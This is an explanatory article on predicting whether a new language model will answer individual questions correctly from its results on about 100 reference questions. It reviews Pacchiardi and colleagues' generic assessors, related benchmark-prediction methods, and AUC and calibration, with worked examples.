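# Predicting whether a new language model will answer a given question correctly from its results on 100 reference questions

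## What is predicted, and why a benchmark average is not enough

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces text in reply. Researchers usually measure a model's ability by running it on a benchmark, a large fixed collection of questions with known answers, and reporting the share it gets right. Predicting success question by question instead means estimating the probability that a particular model will answer a particular prompt correctly. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) proposed a way to do this for a newly released model. The new model answers about 100 reference questions, and a classifier trained on earlier models' results uses its performance on them to predict whether it will answer other questions correctly. The predictions were nearly as good as those of a classifier trained on thousands of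 the new model's own results when the questions were of a familiar kind, but they were considerably worse on unfamiliar kinds.

People who use a model need to predict whether it will answer a given question correctly. For example, a company that has a model read contracts must decide whether to act on its reading of each new one. It can't check the reading against a known correct answer because, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, if it had the answer it wouldn't need to ask the model. A benchmark score of 80 percent gives the chance of a correct answer to a question drawn at random from the benchmark, and the new contract did not come from there. Even if it had, the model could score 80 percent while reading nearly all short contracts correctly and hardly any long ones.

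*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the paper by Lexin Zhou and colleagues that gave this line of research its name, compares six hypothetical self-driving systems that each perform at 62.5 percent overall. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, and another's on how thick the fog is. Predicting the failures of two more requires both facts, and the failures of the last two follow no simple pattern in either. A passenger about to set out on a straight road in fog has good reason to choose the system that fails only on bends, but can't identify it from the six identical averages.

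Breaking the average down by topic is only a limited help. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, a study of AI agents in cooperative games, point out that a system scoring 30 percent in one domain and 80 percent in another is not necessarily better at the second, since the questions there may be easier. The two scores apply only to new data with the same domains at the same levels of difficulty. For general-purpose models, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) add in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that no fixed benchmark can represent everything people use them for. Users cannot safely rely on their own judgement either. The same paper cites an experiment by Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than chance, and another by Vafa and colleagues in which people tended to overestimate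 how well models would do, particularly larger models when the stakes were high.

### Assessors

Call one prompt given to a model, with an answer that can be marked right or wrong, an *instance*. A benchmark run produces thousands of marked instances, and averaging them throws most of the information away. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, proposed to keep it, by training a second model on the marks. They called this second model an *assessor* and wrote it as a conditional probability:

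R̂(r | π, μ) ≈ Pr(R(π, μ) = r)

Here π is a description of the AI system, μ a description of the instance, and r the score. With right-or-wrong marking, r is 1 or 0, so the assessor's output reduces to one number, the estimated probability of success. The paper's title is deliberately provocative, since training a system on its own test questions is a classic way to cheat in machine learning. It is harmless here because only the assessor, not the system under test, trains on the test results. Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors wanted every deployed AI system to come with its own assessor.

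The assessors discussed here take the prompt as input, not the model's answer, so a user can consult them before running the model. A model's own confidence, the probability it assigns to its output, is available only after running the model. *Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) applied such an assessor to data-preparation tasks, such as rewriting dates or names in a standard format. It used records from 26 language models, four of them versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 22 from Google. The assessor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a branching series of simple tests on the input. With 100 trees, it needed roughly 1,450 comparisons per prediction, far less computation than running a model with billions of parameters.

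They then refused to run GPT-3 on any instance that the assessor gave less than a 1 percent chance of success. This removed about 5,340 of some 24,600 test cases. Of those, 5,114 were failures, which is 46 percent of all the failures, and 226 were cases GPT-3 would have got right. The filter is an impressive way to save money but a less impressive guide to which answers to trust, because GPT-3 still got 6,004 of the 19,485 remaining cases wrong, nearly a third. Somebody who needs reliable answers would have to set the threshold far higher than 1 percent, and would lose more correct answers.

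*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* concludes from such possibilities that developers should put predictability ahead of performance, because even a patchy system is useful if one can mark out in advance the conditions under which it works. The paper also acknowledges that a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so one has to look for a good trade-off between predictability and competence. It defines a system's unpredictability as the error left over by the best predictor that can be built with a given amount of data and computing. On that definition, a weak assessor's failure does not show that a model's mistakes are patternless. A better assessor might find a pattern, though if the model's behaviour is partly random, some error will remain however much data and computing is used.

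An assessor needs each prompt represented as numbers. For the data-preparation tasks, 54 yes-or-no features of each text were enough, such as whether it contains a digit or begins with a lower-case letter, but these would be of little use on a question of law. Pacchiardi and colleagues mostly used *embeddings* instead, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If a model has failed on several questions about compound interest, a classifier working from embeddings can lower its estimate of the model's chance of answering the next one correctly. Embeddings can be misleading, though, because two sums may be worded almost identically and differ greatly in difficulty.

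How well this works depends on how much the new question differs from the old ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues assembled 22 datasets of reasoning questions, with 37,529 instances in total. They tested the assessor *in distribution* by shuffling the datasets together and setting some instances aside at random, so it had trained on the same mix of datasets. They tested it *out of distribution* by keeping, for example, all the arithmetic out of training and then testing on that. The company with the contract may be in either position, and it may not be easy to tell which.

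### Ranking and calibration

One way to judge an assessor's probabilities is by whether they are higher for successes than for failures. The usual measure of this is the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that the assessor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure.

Suppose a model answers five prompts, three correctly and two incorrectly. Beforehand, the assessor estimated the probability of a correct answer as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 for the three successes, and 0.5 and 0.2 for the two failures. There are six ways to pair a success with a failure, and the success has the higher probability in all but one of them (0.4 against 0.5). The AUC is the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, which is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

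If we use the benchmark average as an assessor, every prompt gets the same score. The model got three out of five, so that score is 0.6. Every pair is then a tie, and since a tie counts as half, the AUC is exactly 0.5. An average of 0.95 would give the same AUC, because even a high average can't distinguish the questions a model will get right from those it will get wrong.

The forecast of 0.6 is still well calibrated, because the model did succeed on 60 percent of the prompts. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among prompts given 0.8, for example, a model should succeed on about 80 percent. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe an assessor that ranks prompts perfectly but is badly calibrated. It gives 0.51 to every success and 0.49 to every failure, so its AUC is 1, but the model always succeeds on prompts given 0.51 and never on those given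 0.49. A user who acts only on probabilities above 0.9 would never act on this assessor's predictions.

The Brier score is sensitive to both faults. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The assessor in this example gets 0.24. If half the answers are right, predicting 0.5 every time gets 0.25, which is only slightly worse.

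Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. With enough graded results, one can map the predicted probabilities onto observed success rates without changing their order, but this cannot correct a wrong order. In the data-preparation experiment, the assessor ranked GPT-3's results almost as well as GPT-3's own confidence did, with an AUC of 0.916 against 0.929, but the part of its Brier score due to poor calibration was almost five times as large. For example, the assessor gave every rejected case a less than 1 percent chance of success, but GPT-3 got 226 of the 5,340 right, which is over 4 percent.

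Pacchiardi and colleagues measured their assessors by AUC because its end points do not shift with the proportion of right answers, which allows comparison across different test sets. AUC measures only how well an assessor ranks questions by the chance of a right answer, so their results do not show whether the model answers nine in ten questions correctly when the assessor gives each a 0.9 chance of success.

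### Describing a new model

The simplest assessor to build is a *specific assessor*, which is trained on one model's results and usable only for that model. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark of how predictable language models are, pairs 41 models with twelve assessors each, for a total of 492 pairings. But every new model has to answer a large set of questions before training can begin. In the 2024 experiments, that meant 26,270 marked answers per model on the reasoning collection and 3,000 on a second, smaller one, though cutting the training data for the larger collection to 3,000 instances usually made little difference. This work has to be repeated often, because companies such as OpenAI retire old versions as they release new ones, which forces developers to switch, and cheap fine-tuning has multiplied the number of openly available models. A model may be close to retirement by the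 time its assessor is ready.

A *generic assessor* avoids this repetition by covering many models and taking a description of the model as part of its input. The assessor in *Reject Before You Run* was of this type, and the description improved its predictions. The AUC was about 0.87 without the model's identity or size, and between 0.91 and 0.92 with either of them. But that test used new prompts for models that were already in the assessor's training data. The name of a model that did not exist when the assessor was trained does not help predict its results. The assessor could still use a new model's size, and facts about its architecture and training data if they were available. Developers of commercial models often do not publish these facts, and those who do have no standard format for them.

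Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore describe a model only by its behaviour. They fix a *reference set* of about 100 instances and run every model on it, including the new one. Each model's results, recorded as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, form its *success vector*, which the assessor receives as input instead of the model's size and architecture. Anyone who can prompt the model and mark its answers can obtain this vector without the developer's help. The method assumes that models which fail the same reference questions will tend to fail the same questions elsewhere. This seems reasonable for a new model that resembles the old ones, but riskier for one that combines strengths and weaknesses in a way no earlier model did.

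### Estimating a whole-benchmark score is another task

This proposal is easy to confuse with *tinyBenchmarks*, a paper from the same year that also runs a new model on about 100 questions. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) wanted to make benchmarking cheaper, and they cite a cost of over $10,000 in usage fees to run a single model on HELM, a well-known collection of tests. They sought to estimate the total score. With 100 chosen questions, they could estimate a model's accuracy on the 14,000 questions of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, to within about two percentage points on average.

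Their main tool was *item response theory* (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing. Given a table of who answered which question correctly, IRT infers the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the simplest version the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This gives 0.5 when ability equals difficulty, 0.73 when ability is one unit higher, and 0.27 when it is one unit lower. Maia Polo and colleagues use a richer form in which each model has several abilities and each question has its own weights for how much it depends on each ability. They first estimate each question's parameters from the results of earlier models that took the entire benchmark. They then estimate the new model's abilities from its answers to the 100 reference questions, and the formula gives the probability that it will answer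 each of the roughly 13,900 remaining questions correctly. The estimated benchmark score averages these probabilities together with the model's marks on the 100 reference questions. The best variant combines this estimate with a weighted average of those marks.

*tinyBenchmarks* does predict results on single questions as an intermediate step, but these predictions do not help the company with the contract, for two reasons. First, an average over thousands of questions can be accurate while the individual probabilities are poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Second, and more fundamentally, the formula needs the question's difficulty, which IRT obtains only from earlier models' marked answers to that same question. The formula therefore cannot be used for a prompt that nobody has put to a model before, or that nobody can mark. Some relatives of IRT avoid this problem by computing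 difficulty from features of the question, though Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues note that most of these more advanced models have yet to be used in AI. The generic assessor also avoids it, because it needs only the new question's text, which it receives as numbers derived from an embedding. Marking is needed only for the reference questions, whose answers are already known.

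## Building the predictor, step by step

Most of the work of building a generic assessor happens before the new model appears. It consists of collecting earlier models' results, splitting them, choosing a reference set, representing each prompt as numbers, training classifiers and picking the best one. After that, the new model only has to answer the reference questions.

### Collecting and splitting earlier results

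The starting point is a table with a row for each earlier model and a column for each instance. A cell holds 1 if the model got the instance right and 0 if it did not. Pacchiardi and colleagues made one such table by running 14 OpenAI models on KindsOfReasoning, their reasoning collection. They took another from HELM-Lite, a reduced version of HELM with published results for 30 models from several companies. They dropped the parts that award partial credit, such as translation. They also dropped tasks where some models had seen more worked examples in the prompt than others, since a difference in scores might then come from the prompt rather than the model.

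The marks are slightly noisy. A marking program may accept only an exact match, or any reply that contains the expected answer, but it is hard to find a rule that always agrees with a human judge on free-form answers. Some randomness also remained in the models' answers, even with temperature (the setting that controls how randomly they choose words) at zero.

A model's success vector has gaps unless the model has been graded on every reference question, which makes it hard to pool published results from laboratories that ran different tests. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) avoids this problem by describing models through embeddings of their responses, so the earlier models need not have answered the same questions. However, its method predicts benchmark scores and would need adapting to predict whether a model will answer a single question correctly.

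The next step is to split the table by both instance and model. Splitting only by instance would test the assessor on new questions but with models it was trained on. For the in-distribution test on KindsOfReasoning, Pacchiardi and colleagues used 21,016 instances and eight models for training, 5,254 instances and two models for validation (choosing between versions of the assessor), and 11,259 instances and four models for the final test. They chose test models that were as different from the others as possible. These were the four versions of GPT-4 in KindsOfReasoning and all the Anthropic and Meta models in HELM-Lite.

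### Choosing the reference set

The reference set is a small part of the training instances. Pacchiardi and colleagues tried six systematic ways of choosing it, by combining two selection procedures with three descriptions of an instance:

- its embedding, which makes instances alike if their texts have similar meanings;
- its past successes, meaning its column in the table, which makes instances alike if the same models got them right;
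- its IRT values, ten numbers inferred from the past successes that represent what the instance demands of a model.

One way to choose the reference set is k-means clustering, which sorts the questions into one group for each place in the set, keeping each question close to its group's average. The question nearest each average then goes into the reference set. If the questions are described by which earlier models answered them correctly, the ideal representative is a question that models get right exactly when they get the rest of its group right. Maia Polo and colleagues used clustering on past successes and on IRT values. They warned that patterns of success can change over time and expected IRT values to be more robust.

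The other procedure, factor analysis, treats the numbers describing an instance as mixtures of a few hidden factors, plus noise. Each instance has a value on each factor, and the procedure picks the instances whose values are furthest from zero, taking about the same number for each factor. To pick 35 instances using ten factors, for example, it takes four for each of the first five factors and three for each of the other five.

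Pacchiardi and colleagues compared these six methods with choosing the reference set at random. They also tried "random best of 20", which means drawing 20 random sets, training an assessor with each, and keeping the set that performs best.

Random choice did about as well as the systematic methods. On the test models, an assessor restricted to a random reference set often performed about the same as one chosen from all the options, and where they differed, each was ahead about equally often. This may be because many of the instances are redundant. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), a survey of ways to shrink training datasets, notes that a random subset of redundant data still covers much of it. The survey also says that random choice tends to fall behind when more than 90 percent of the data is discarded, and keeping 100 instances out of 21,016 discards 99.5 percent.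 But a reference set is only needed to tell models apart, which probably takes fewer examples than training a model. The methods that use past successes also had little data, with only eight training models in one collection and 18 in the other.

Careful selection may be more useful when there are more earlier models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes a method that adds questions one at a time. It favours questions whose results help predict a model's total score but overlap little with the results on questions already chosen. Combined with a better way of predicting from the chosen questions, this method beat random choice and clustering with 30 or 50 earlier models, but it did poorly with very few. These tests predicted total scores, so the advantage may not carry over to single answers. For a first attempt,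 it would be hard to justify anything more elaborate than a random set, which needs no computation and no earlier results.

### Turning prompts into numbers

The embeddings came from an OpenAI model that turns each prompt into a list of 3,072 numbers. OpenAI trained the model so that the first part of the list also works as an embedding. In tests with specific assessors, performance stopped improving at about 1,024 numbers, so Pacchiardi and colleagues kept the first 1,024. They also tried simpler features, such as word frequencies and averages of word vectors. The OpenAI embeddings generally worked better on familiar kinds of question, but on unfamiliar kinds they often did worse than Word2vec, a word-vector method from 2013.

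Another option is to describe a prompt by its similarity to each reference question. The measure is *cosine similarity*, which for two embeddings u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Using a prompt's similarity to each of the 100 reference questions reduces its description from 1,024 numbers to 100. These similarities worked better than the embeddings themselves more often than not. A likely reason is that each similarity has a matching entry in the success vector. The seventeenth similarity shows how close the prompt is to the seventeenth reference question, and the seventeenth entry shows whether the model got that question right. A classifier that receives the raw embedding has to learn from the training data how the embedding relates to the entries in the success vector.

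Neither option measures a question's difficulty directly. Zhou and colleagues come closer by rating the demands that each prompt makes on a model.

### Training the classifier

Write g(m) for the success vector of model m, f(p) for the features of prompt p, and z(m, p) for the mark, 1 or 0, that the model received on that prompt. The classifier h takes g(m) and f(p) joined into one list and returns a probability of success. Training adjusts h to make the following total as small as possible:

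Σₘ Σₚ ℓ( h(g(m), f(p)), z(m, p) )

The sums run over all training models and training instances. The loss ℓ penalizes bad predictions. In logistic regression, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For example, if the predictor gives a 0.9 probability of success, the loss is 0.11 if the language model succeeds and 2.30 if it fails.

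With eight models and 21,016 instances, the total has 168,128 terms but only eight different success vectors. The classifier is therefore trained on many prompts but very few examples of how models differ, and it may fit peculiarities of those eight models. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, also describe new models by their right and wrong answers, to send each prompt to the most suitable model. They warn of overfitting when the vector has about 1,000 entries or more, and propose averaging a model's results within groups of similar prompts.

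Pacchiardi and colleagues tried two types of classifier, logistic regression and XGBoost. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. They used it with penalties that keep the weights small, including L1, which sets many weights to zero. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones.

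### Why success and similarity must be multiplied

A logistic regression that only adds its inputs cannot use the success vector to rank prompts. With an intercept c and lists of weights a and b, its score is

score(m, p) = c + a·g(m) + b·f(p)

and the probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^−score). For any one model, a·g(m) is the same number whatever the prompt. It cancels when we compare two prompts, p and q:

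score(m, p) − score(m, q) = b·(f(p) − f(q))

The reference answers move all of a model's scores up or down together, so a model that is good at arithmetic and bad at law gets the same ranking of prompts as a model with the opposite strengths. The shift may improve calibration, but it doesn't change the AUC for that model.

Multiplying each similarity by the corresponding mark removes this limit. Here is an invented example with five reference questions. The new model's success vector is (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), and a new prompt's similarities to the five questions are (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Suppose the intercept is −1 and every product has a weight of 2. Only the questions the model got right contribute, so

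score = −1 + 2 × (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1) = 2.2

which gives a probability of 0.90. If the model had got the first question wrong, the score would have been −1 + 2 × (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.4, and the probability 0.60.

A second invented prompt has similarities (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.3). Its predicted probability of a correct answer is 0.86 with the original success vector and 0.83 if the first answer was wrong. The original model is therefore more likely to answer the first prompt correctly (0.90 against 0.86), but a model that failed the first question is more likely to answer the second correctly (0.83 against 0.60). The additive formula cannot reverse the order of two prompts in this way.

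In the example, a failed reference question contributes nothing, however similar it is to the prompt. Pacchiardi and colleagues kept the plain similarities and marks as inputs alongside the products. If a plain similarity has a negative weight, a prompt that resembles a failed question gets a lower score. If the model got the reference question right, the product can cancel that effect.

XGBoost does not need explicit products, because one branch of a tree can test whether the model got the first reference question right and the next can test whether the prompt is similar to that question. Later systems also combine the two kinds of information by multiplication. The model-selection system in *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (Lai and Ye, 2026) multiplies the representation of each past question by the representation of the model's score on it. Lai and Ye note that adding them would treat the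 same score similarly across very different questions.

### Choosing a combination and using it

Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the different combinations of reference set, prompt features and classifier, and measured the AUC of each on the validation instances, separately for each validation model. They then computed each combination's *win rate*, which is how often it beats the others, and chose the combination with the highest average win rate across the validation models. They didn't average the AUCs because some models are harder to predict than others, which changes the highest AUC any assessor could reach.

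The winners for each division of the data were as follows. "Products" means similarities multiplied by marks, added to the plain similarities.

| Questions kept for the final test | Prompt features | Reference set | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **KindsOfReasoning** | | | |
| Random mix | Similarity | Random best of 20 | XGBoost |
| Arithmetic | Similarity | Factor analysis on embeddings | XGBoost |
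| Causal reasoning | Similarity and products | Clustering on IRT values | XGBoost |
| Logical, spatial and other reasoning | Embeddings | Random | XGBoost |
| World knowledge, common sense | Similarity | Random | XGBoost |
| **HELM-Lite** | | | |
| Random mix | Similarity and products | Clustering on embeddings | Logistic regression (L1) |
| Mathematics | Embeddings | Clustering on past successes | XGBoost |
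| Law | Similarity and products | Random | Logistic regression (L1) |
| Common sense, medicine, other subjects | Similarity and products | Clustering on past successes | Logistic regression (L1) |

Six of the nine winning predictors used XGBoost, and seven used similarity, with or without products. Logistic regression won only with the products, as expected from the argument about ranking. No method of choosing the reference set was clearly best, and four of the nine winners used a random set or the best of 20 random sets.

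The table is weak evidence for any particular recipe, because each choice depended on only two validation models in KindsOfReasoning and four in HELM-Lite. The validation questions also came from the same mix of datasets as the training questions, so even in the arithmetic row, the winning combination is the one that did best on questions other than arithmetic. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that validating on a different mix might prevent some of the overfitting they saw on unfamiliar questions.

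None of these choices uses the new model's results. Once the assessor is ready, the evaluator runs the new model on the reference set and marks its answers to get the success vector g(m). For each new prompt, the evaluator computes the features f(p) and passes them with g(m) to the classifier h, which returns the probability of success. The evaluator can reuse g(m) for every later prompt without retraining the classifier.

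### Where the number 100 comes from

According to the main text of the 2024 paper, performance on the test set levels off at around 100 reference instances, and all the main results use that number. In the appendix, however, performance on the validation data peaked at around 30 instances, though in a few cases it hardly changed with the size of the reference set, and in some it fell when the set was very large. On unfamiliar kinds of question, there was no clear trend.

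These comparisons used only reference sets chosen by clustering on embeddings and only one classifier, XGBoost, so they do not show how many instances are needed with a random set or with logistic regression. Judging the size by test performance also makes the method look slightly better than it would in practice, since a real user has no test results for the new model when choosing the size.

Lai and Ye's results suggest that a few dozen observations can be useful, at least for choosing between models. On a benchmark of questions with images that was held out of training, the average quality of the chosen models' answers was 0.732 with eight observations per model and 0.750 with 64. Using 40 percent of each dataset as observations raised it only to 0.761. Choosing between models is easier than predicting whether one model will answer one question correctly, so these results don't settle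 how large a reference set should be. For an assessor built on other data, a reasonable approach is to try several sizes on the validation models, starting well below 100.

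## How accurate it was on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The 2024 experiments included nine tests. Two used a random mix of questions, one for each collection, and the other seven held out whole subjects. In four of those seven, a simpler method beat the generic assessor.

### The collections and the baselines

KindsOfReasoning covers ten kinds of reasoning, from arithmetic and spatial reasoning to analogy. One of its datasets has only 32 questions, about logical arguments, while arithmetic makes up about 40 percent of all the instances. Pacchiardi and colleagues used only part of some large datasets to save money, but they kept all the arithmetic because its prompts are short. In two logic datasets, with 2,069 instances between them, the source had replaced the correct option with "none is correct", so a model could succeed only by rejecting every other option.

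The usable part of HELM-Lite is much smaller, with 4,285 questions on common sense, mathematics, medicine, law and a few college subjects. But its models are more varied. The 18 training models came from nine developers, and the eight test models were four versions of Anthropic's Claude and four of Meta's Llama.

The main comparisons were with three other assessors:

- The specific assessor trained on the new model's own results on all the training questions.
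- "Reference only" trained on the new model's answers to the reference questions and ignored all earlier models.
- "All train data" pooled the earlier models' results as if they came from a single model and ignored the new one. It therefore gives a prompt the same probability of success whichever new model is to answer it.

The last two each use half of the generic assessor's information. If either predicts as well as the generic assessor, combining the two halves doesn't help.

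### Familiar questions

On familiar (in-distribution) questions, the specific assessor always beat the generic one, usually by a small margin. The generic assessor almost always matched or beat both "reference only" and "all train data", so combining the two was worthwhile. Pacchiardi and colleagues plot the AUCs but don't list them, so the margins can only be estimated from the plots.

An assessor can also get a good AUC on a mixture of datasets just by recognising which dataset each question comes from. Suppose half the test questions come from a dataset where the model gets 90 percent right, and half from one where it gets 50 percent right. An assessor that gives every question its dataset's average, 0.9 or 0.5, can't distinguish between questions from the same dataset. But when a random success is paired with a random failure, the success has the higher score in 54 percent of pairs, the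 scores tie in 40 percent, and the failure has the higher score in 6 percent. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.74.

KindsOfReasoning mixes 22 datasets, so some of the accuracy in distribution probably arises this way. Such accuracy would help a company whose documents range from easy types to hard ones, but it would be of little use to one that needs to know which of a thousand similar contracts the model will misread.

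### Unfamiliar questions

The table lists the seven out-of-distribution tests. A "simpler baseline" is "reference only" or "all train data".

| Subject held out | Test questions | Did a simpler baseline beat the generic assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| **KindsOfReasoning** | | |
| Arithmetic | 14,943 | No |
| Causal reasoning | 11,648 | Yes |
| Logical, spatial and other reasoning | 10,938 | Yes |
| World knowledge, common sense | 8,481 | No |
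| **HELM-Lite** | | |
| Mathematics | 1,312 | Yes |
| Law | 1,557 | No |
| Common sense, medicine, other subjects | 1,416 | Yes |

The generic assessor probably did worse than a baseline in four cases because it overfitted, learning patterns that held for the training subjects but not for the new one. In most of these cases the difference hardly matters, because no method predicted well. The exception is the last row, where the questions stayed fairly predictable and a baseline still did better.

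The specific assessor also had trouble, sometimes predicting less accurately than "reference only", which was trained on far fewer answers from the same model. Either the extra data on other subjects made its predictions worse, or the classifier chosen for it fit those subjects too closely.

Pacchiardi and colleagues say arithmetic also stayed predictable, but this result looks fragile. With a random reference set, the AUC on arithmetic fell below 0.4 in at least one case, which is worse than guessing. Cutting the specific assessor's training data to 3,000 instances also changed its AUC more on arithmetic than on other subjects, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. With no arithmetic in the validation data, a user could not have known in advance which version would work.

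Some of the seven tests also overlap. Four datasets, with 8,373 questions in total, count as both causal reasoning and world knowledge, so nearly all the questions in the world-knowledge test are also in the causal test. The two tests differ mainly in about 3,300 other causal questions, which are test questions in the causal test and training data in the world-knowledge test. Yet a baseline beat the generic assessor in only one of the two. The results are so sensitive to the choice of split that it would be unwise to conclude that the method works for law, say, and fails for mathematics.

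### Are language models inherently unpredictable?

Pacchiardi and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2024 paper that the results suggest "the inherent predictability of LLMs is low". They are more careful in the body, where they write that the embeddings may fail to capture a general pattern and that more informative features might do better. They also suggest that randomness in the models' answers may limit how well success on unfamiliar questions can be predicted.

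The assessor's training and the mix of test questions both changed between the familiar and unfamiliar tests. GPT-4's answers to the arithmetic questions stayed the same, so randomness is a poor explanation for the drop in accuracy. The narrower mix of questions may account for part of the drop, because an assessor gains less from telling datasets apart when there are fewer of them. Testing on arithmetic alone, once with other arithmetic questions in the training data and once without, could separate the two effects.

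The *General Scales* paper, by Zhou and colleagues, gives better evidence that the features were the problem. All three people who wrote the 2024 paper also worked on this one. They and their colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each rating one demand of a question from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is lower for multiple-choice questions than for open ones.

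For example, a well-known test of social understanding asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. This question might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

Zhou and colleagues then trained three kinds of specific assessor for each of 15 models. The first was a random forest given only the 19 ratings. The second was a random forest given averaged GloVe vectors, an older type of word embedding similar to Word2vec. The third was an eight-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. They also trained a single demand-based assessor for all 15 models, which received the model's name along with the ratings.

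The table gives the average AUC for each, with the *expected calibration error* in brackets. This error is the average gap between the predicted probability of success and the actual success rate across groups of predictions with similar probabilities, so 0 is perfect. The averages give more weight to more accurate models. The figures for the specific assessors come from the 2025 preprint, and those for the single assessor from the supplement to the 2026 version in *Nature*.

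| Test questions | Demand ratings | GloVe embeddings | Fine-tuned language model | Demand ratings, one assessor for all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mix | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.838 (0.020) |
| Tasks held out | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.812 (0.029) |
| Whole benchmarks held out | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) | 0.735 (0.049) |

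On familiar questions, the ratings have little advantage over the embeddings in AUC, though they are better calibrated. When whole benchmarks are held out, the embeddings do worse than guessing on average, while the ratings still rank questions fairly well.

For GPT-4o alone, with whole benchmarks held out, the assessors' AUC was 0.826 with demand ratings, 0.740 with the fine-tuned language model and 0.398 with embeddings. All three assessors were predicting results on the same questions, so the low AUC with embeddings doesn't mean that GPT-4o is inherently unpredictable. Likewise, the failure of embedding-based assessors in the 2024 results doesn't show that a better assessor would fail.

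Zhou and colleagues did not compare their ratings with the newer OpenAI embeddings used in 2024, although Word2vec often beat those embeddings on unfamiliar questions.

Some of the ratings' predictive power comes from the way people write benchmark questions, and that part may not carry over to a company's contracts. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues report an assessor that used only three of the 19 ratings: how unusual the question is, how much work it involves and how hard it is to guess. None of these measures a skill, yet with whole benchmarks held out, the assessor's AUC was 0.644, far above the 0.480 for embeddings. The other 16 ratings alone did better, though, with an AUC of 0.731.

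Even with the full set of ratings, predictions were less accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks, with the AUC falling from 0.839 to 0.747. Zhou and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to their data. Their 63 tasks leave many combinations of demands uncovered, and few of the questions are hard enough to make the strongest models fail. They expect that wider coverage could make predictions on new benchmarks as accurate as those on familiar questions, but they have not yet tested this.

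Some prediction errors will remain whatever features the predictor uses. A model will sometimes guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question by luck, and a model may have memorised one question but not a similar one. Zhou and colleagues add that answers vary more from reasoning models, which work through a long series of steps before answering, because people usually run them at a temperature well above zero. Two phrasings of the same question can also get different answers, though this happens less with recent models. The programs that mark the answers and rate the questions also make mistakes.

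Zhou and colleagues discuss these sources of noise but don't estimate their total, and an AUC alone isn't enough to estimate it. In the example with two datasets, the assessor's AUC of 0.74 is consistent with success within each dataset being pure chance, in which case no assessor could do better on average. It is also consistent with success following a pattern that a better assessor could detect. Running a model many times on the same prompts would at least show how much its answers vary by chance.

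### New models

The 2024 experiments roughly measure the effect of changing the model, because the specific assessor was trained on the new model's results and the generic assessor was not. On familiar questions, the gap between the two was generally small, even though the KindsOfReasoning tests went from GPT-3.5 and its predecessors to GPT-4. Changing the subject of the questions reduced accuracy more, including for the specific assessor.

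However, this evidence comes from only a few models, both in training and in the tests. The four test models in KindsOfReasoning are all versions of GPT-4, so they may well share strengths and weaknesses, and the eight in HELM-Lite come from just two companies.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025) compares 11 methods for estimating a model's total benchmark score, using 19 benchmarks. Most of them did worse than a simple approach, which asks the new model a random sample of questions and fits a regression to predict its results on the rest. All the methods depended on the new model being similar to earlier ones, and they became much less effective when it was more accurate than any before it. In that case, none of the existing methods consistently beat averaging the new model's results on a random sample of questions.

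The same paper proposes a method that does consistently beat the plain average, though usually by a modest amount. Bowyer and colleagues fit a regression on the sampled questions, using earlier models' scores to predict the new model's, and then correct the predicted average by the average error on the sample. Suppose the regression predicts a score of 60 percent for the whole benchmark and 58 percent for the sample, but the new model actually gets 66 percent of the sample right. The sample prediction was 8 points too low, so the corrected estimate for the benchmark is 68 percent. This correction can make the average more accurate, but it does not identify which questions the regression got wrong.

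These results concern average scores. Ranking individual questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly may be more reliable. An assessor trained on weaker models may give probabilities that are too low on every question for a stronger model. Its estimate of the total score would then be too low, but the AUC would not change if it still ranked the questions correctly. This may partly explain why the generic assessor worked on GPT-4, though its probabilities could still have been badly calibrated.

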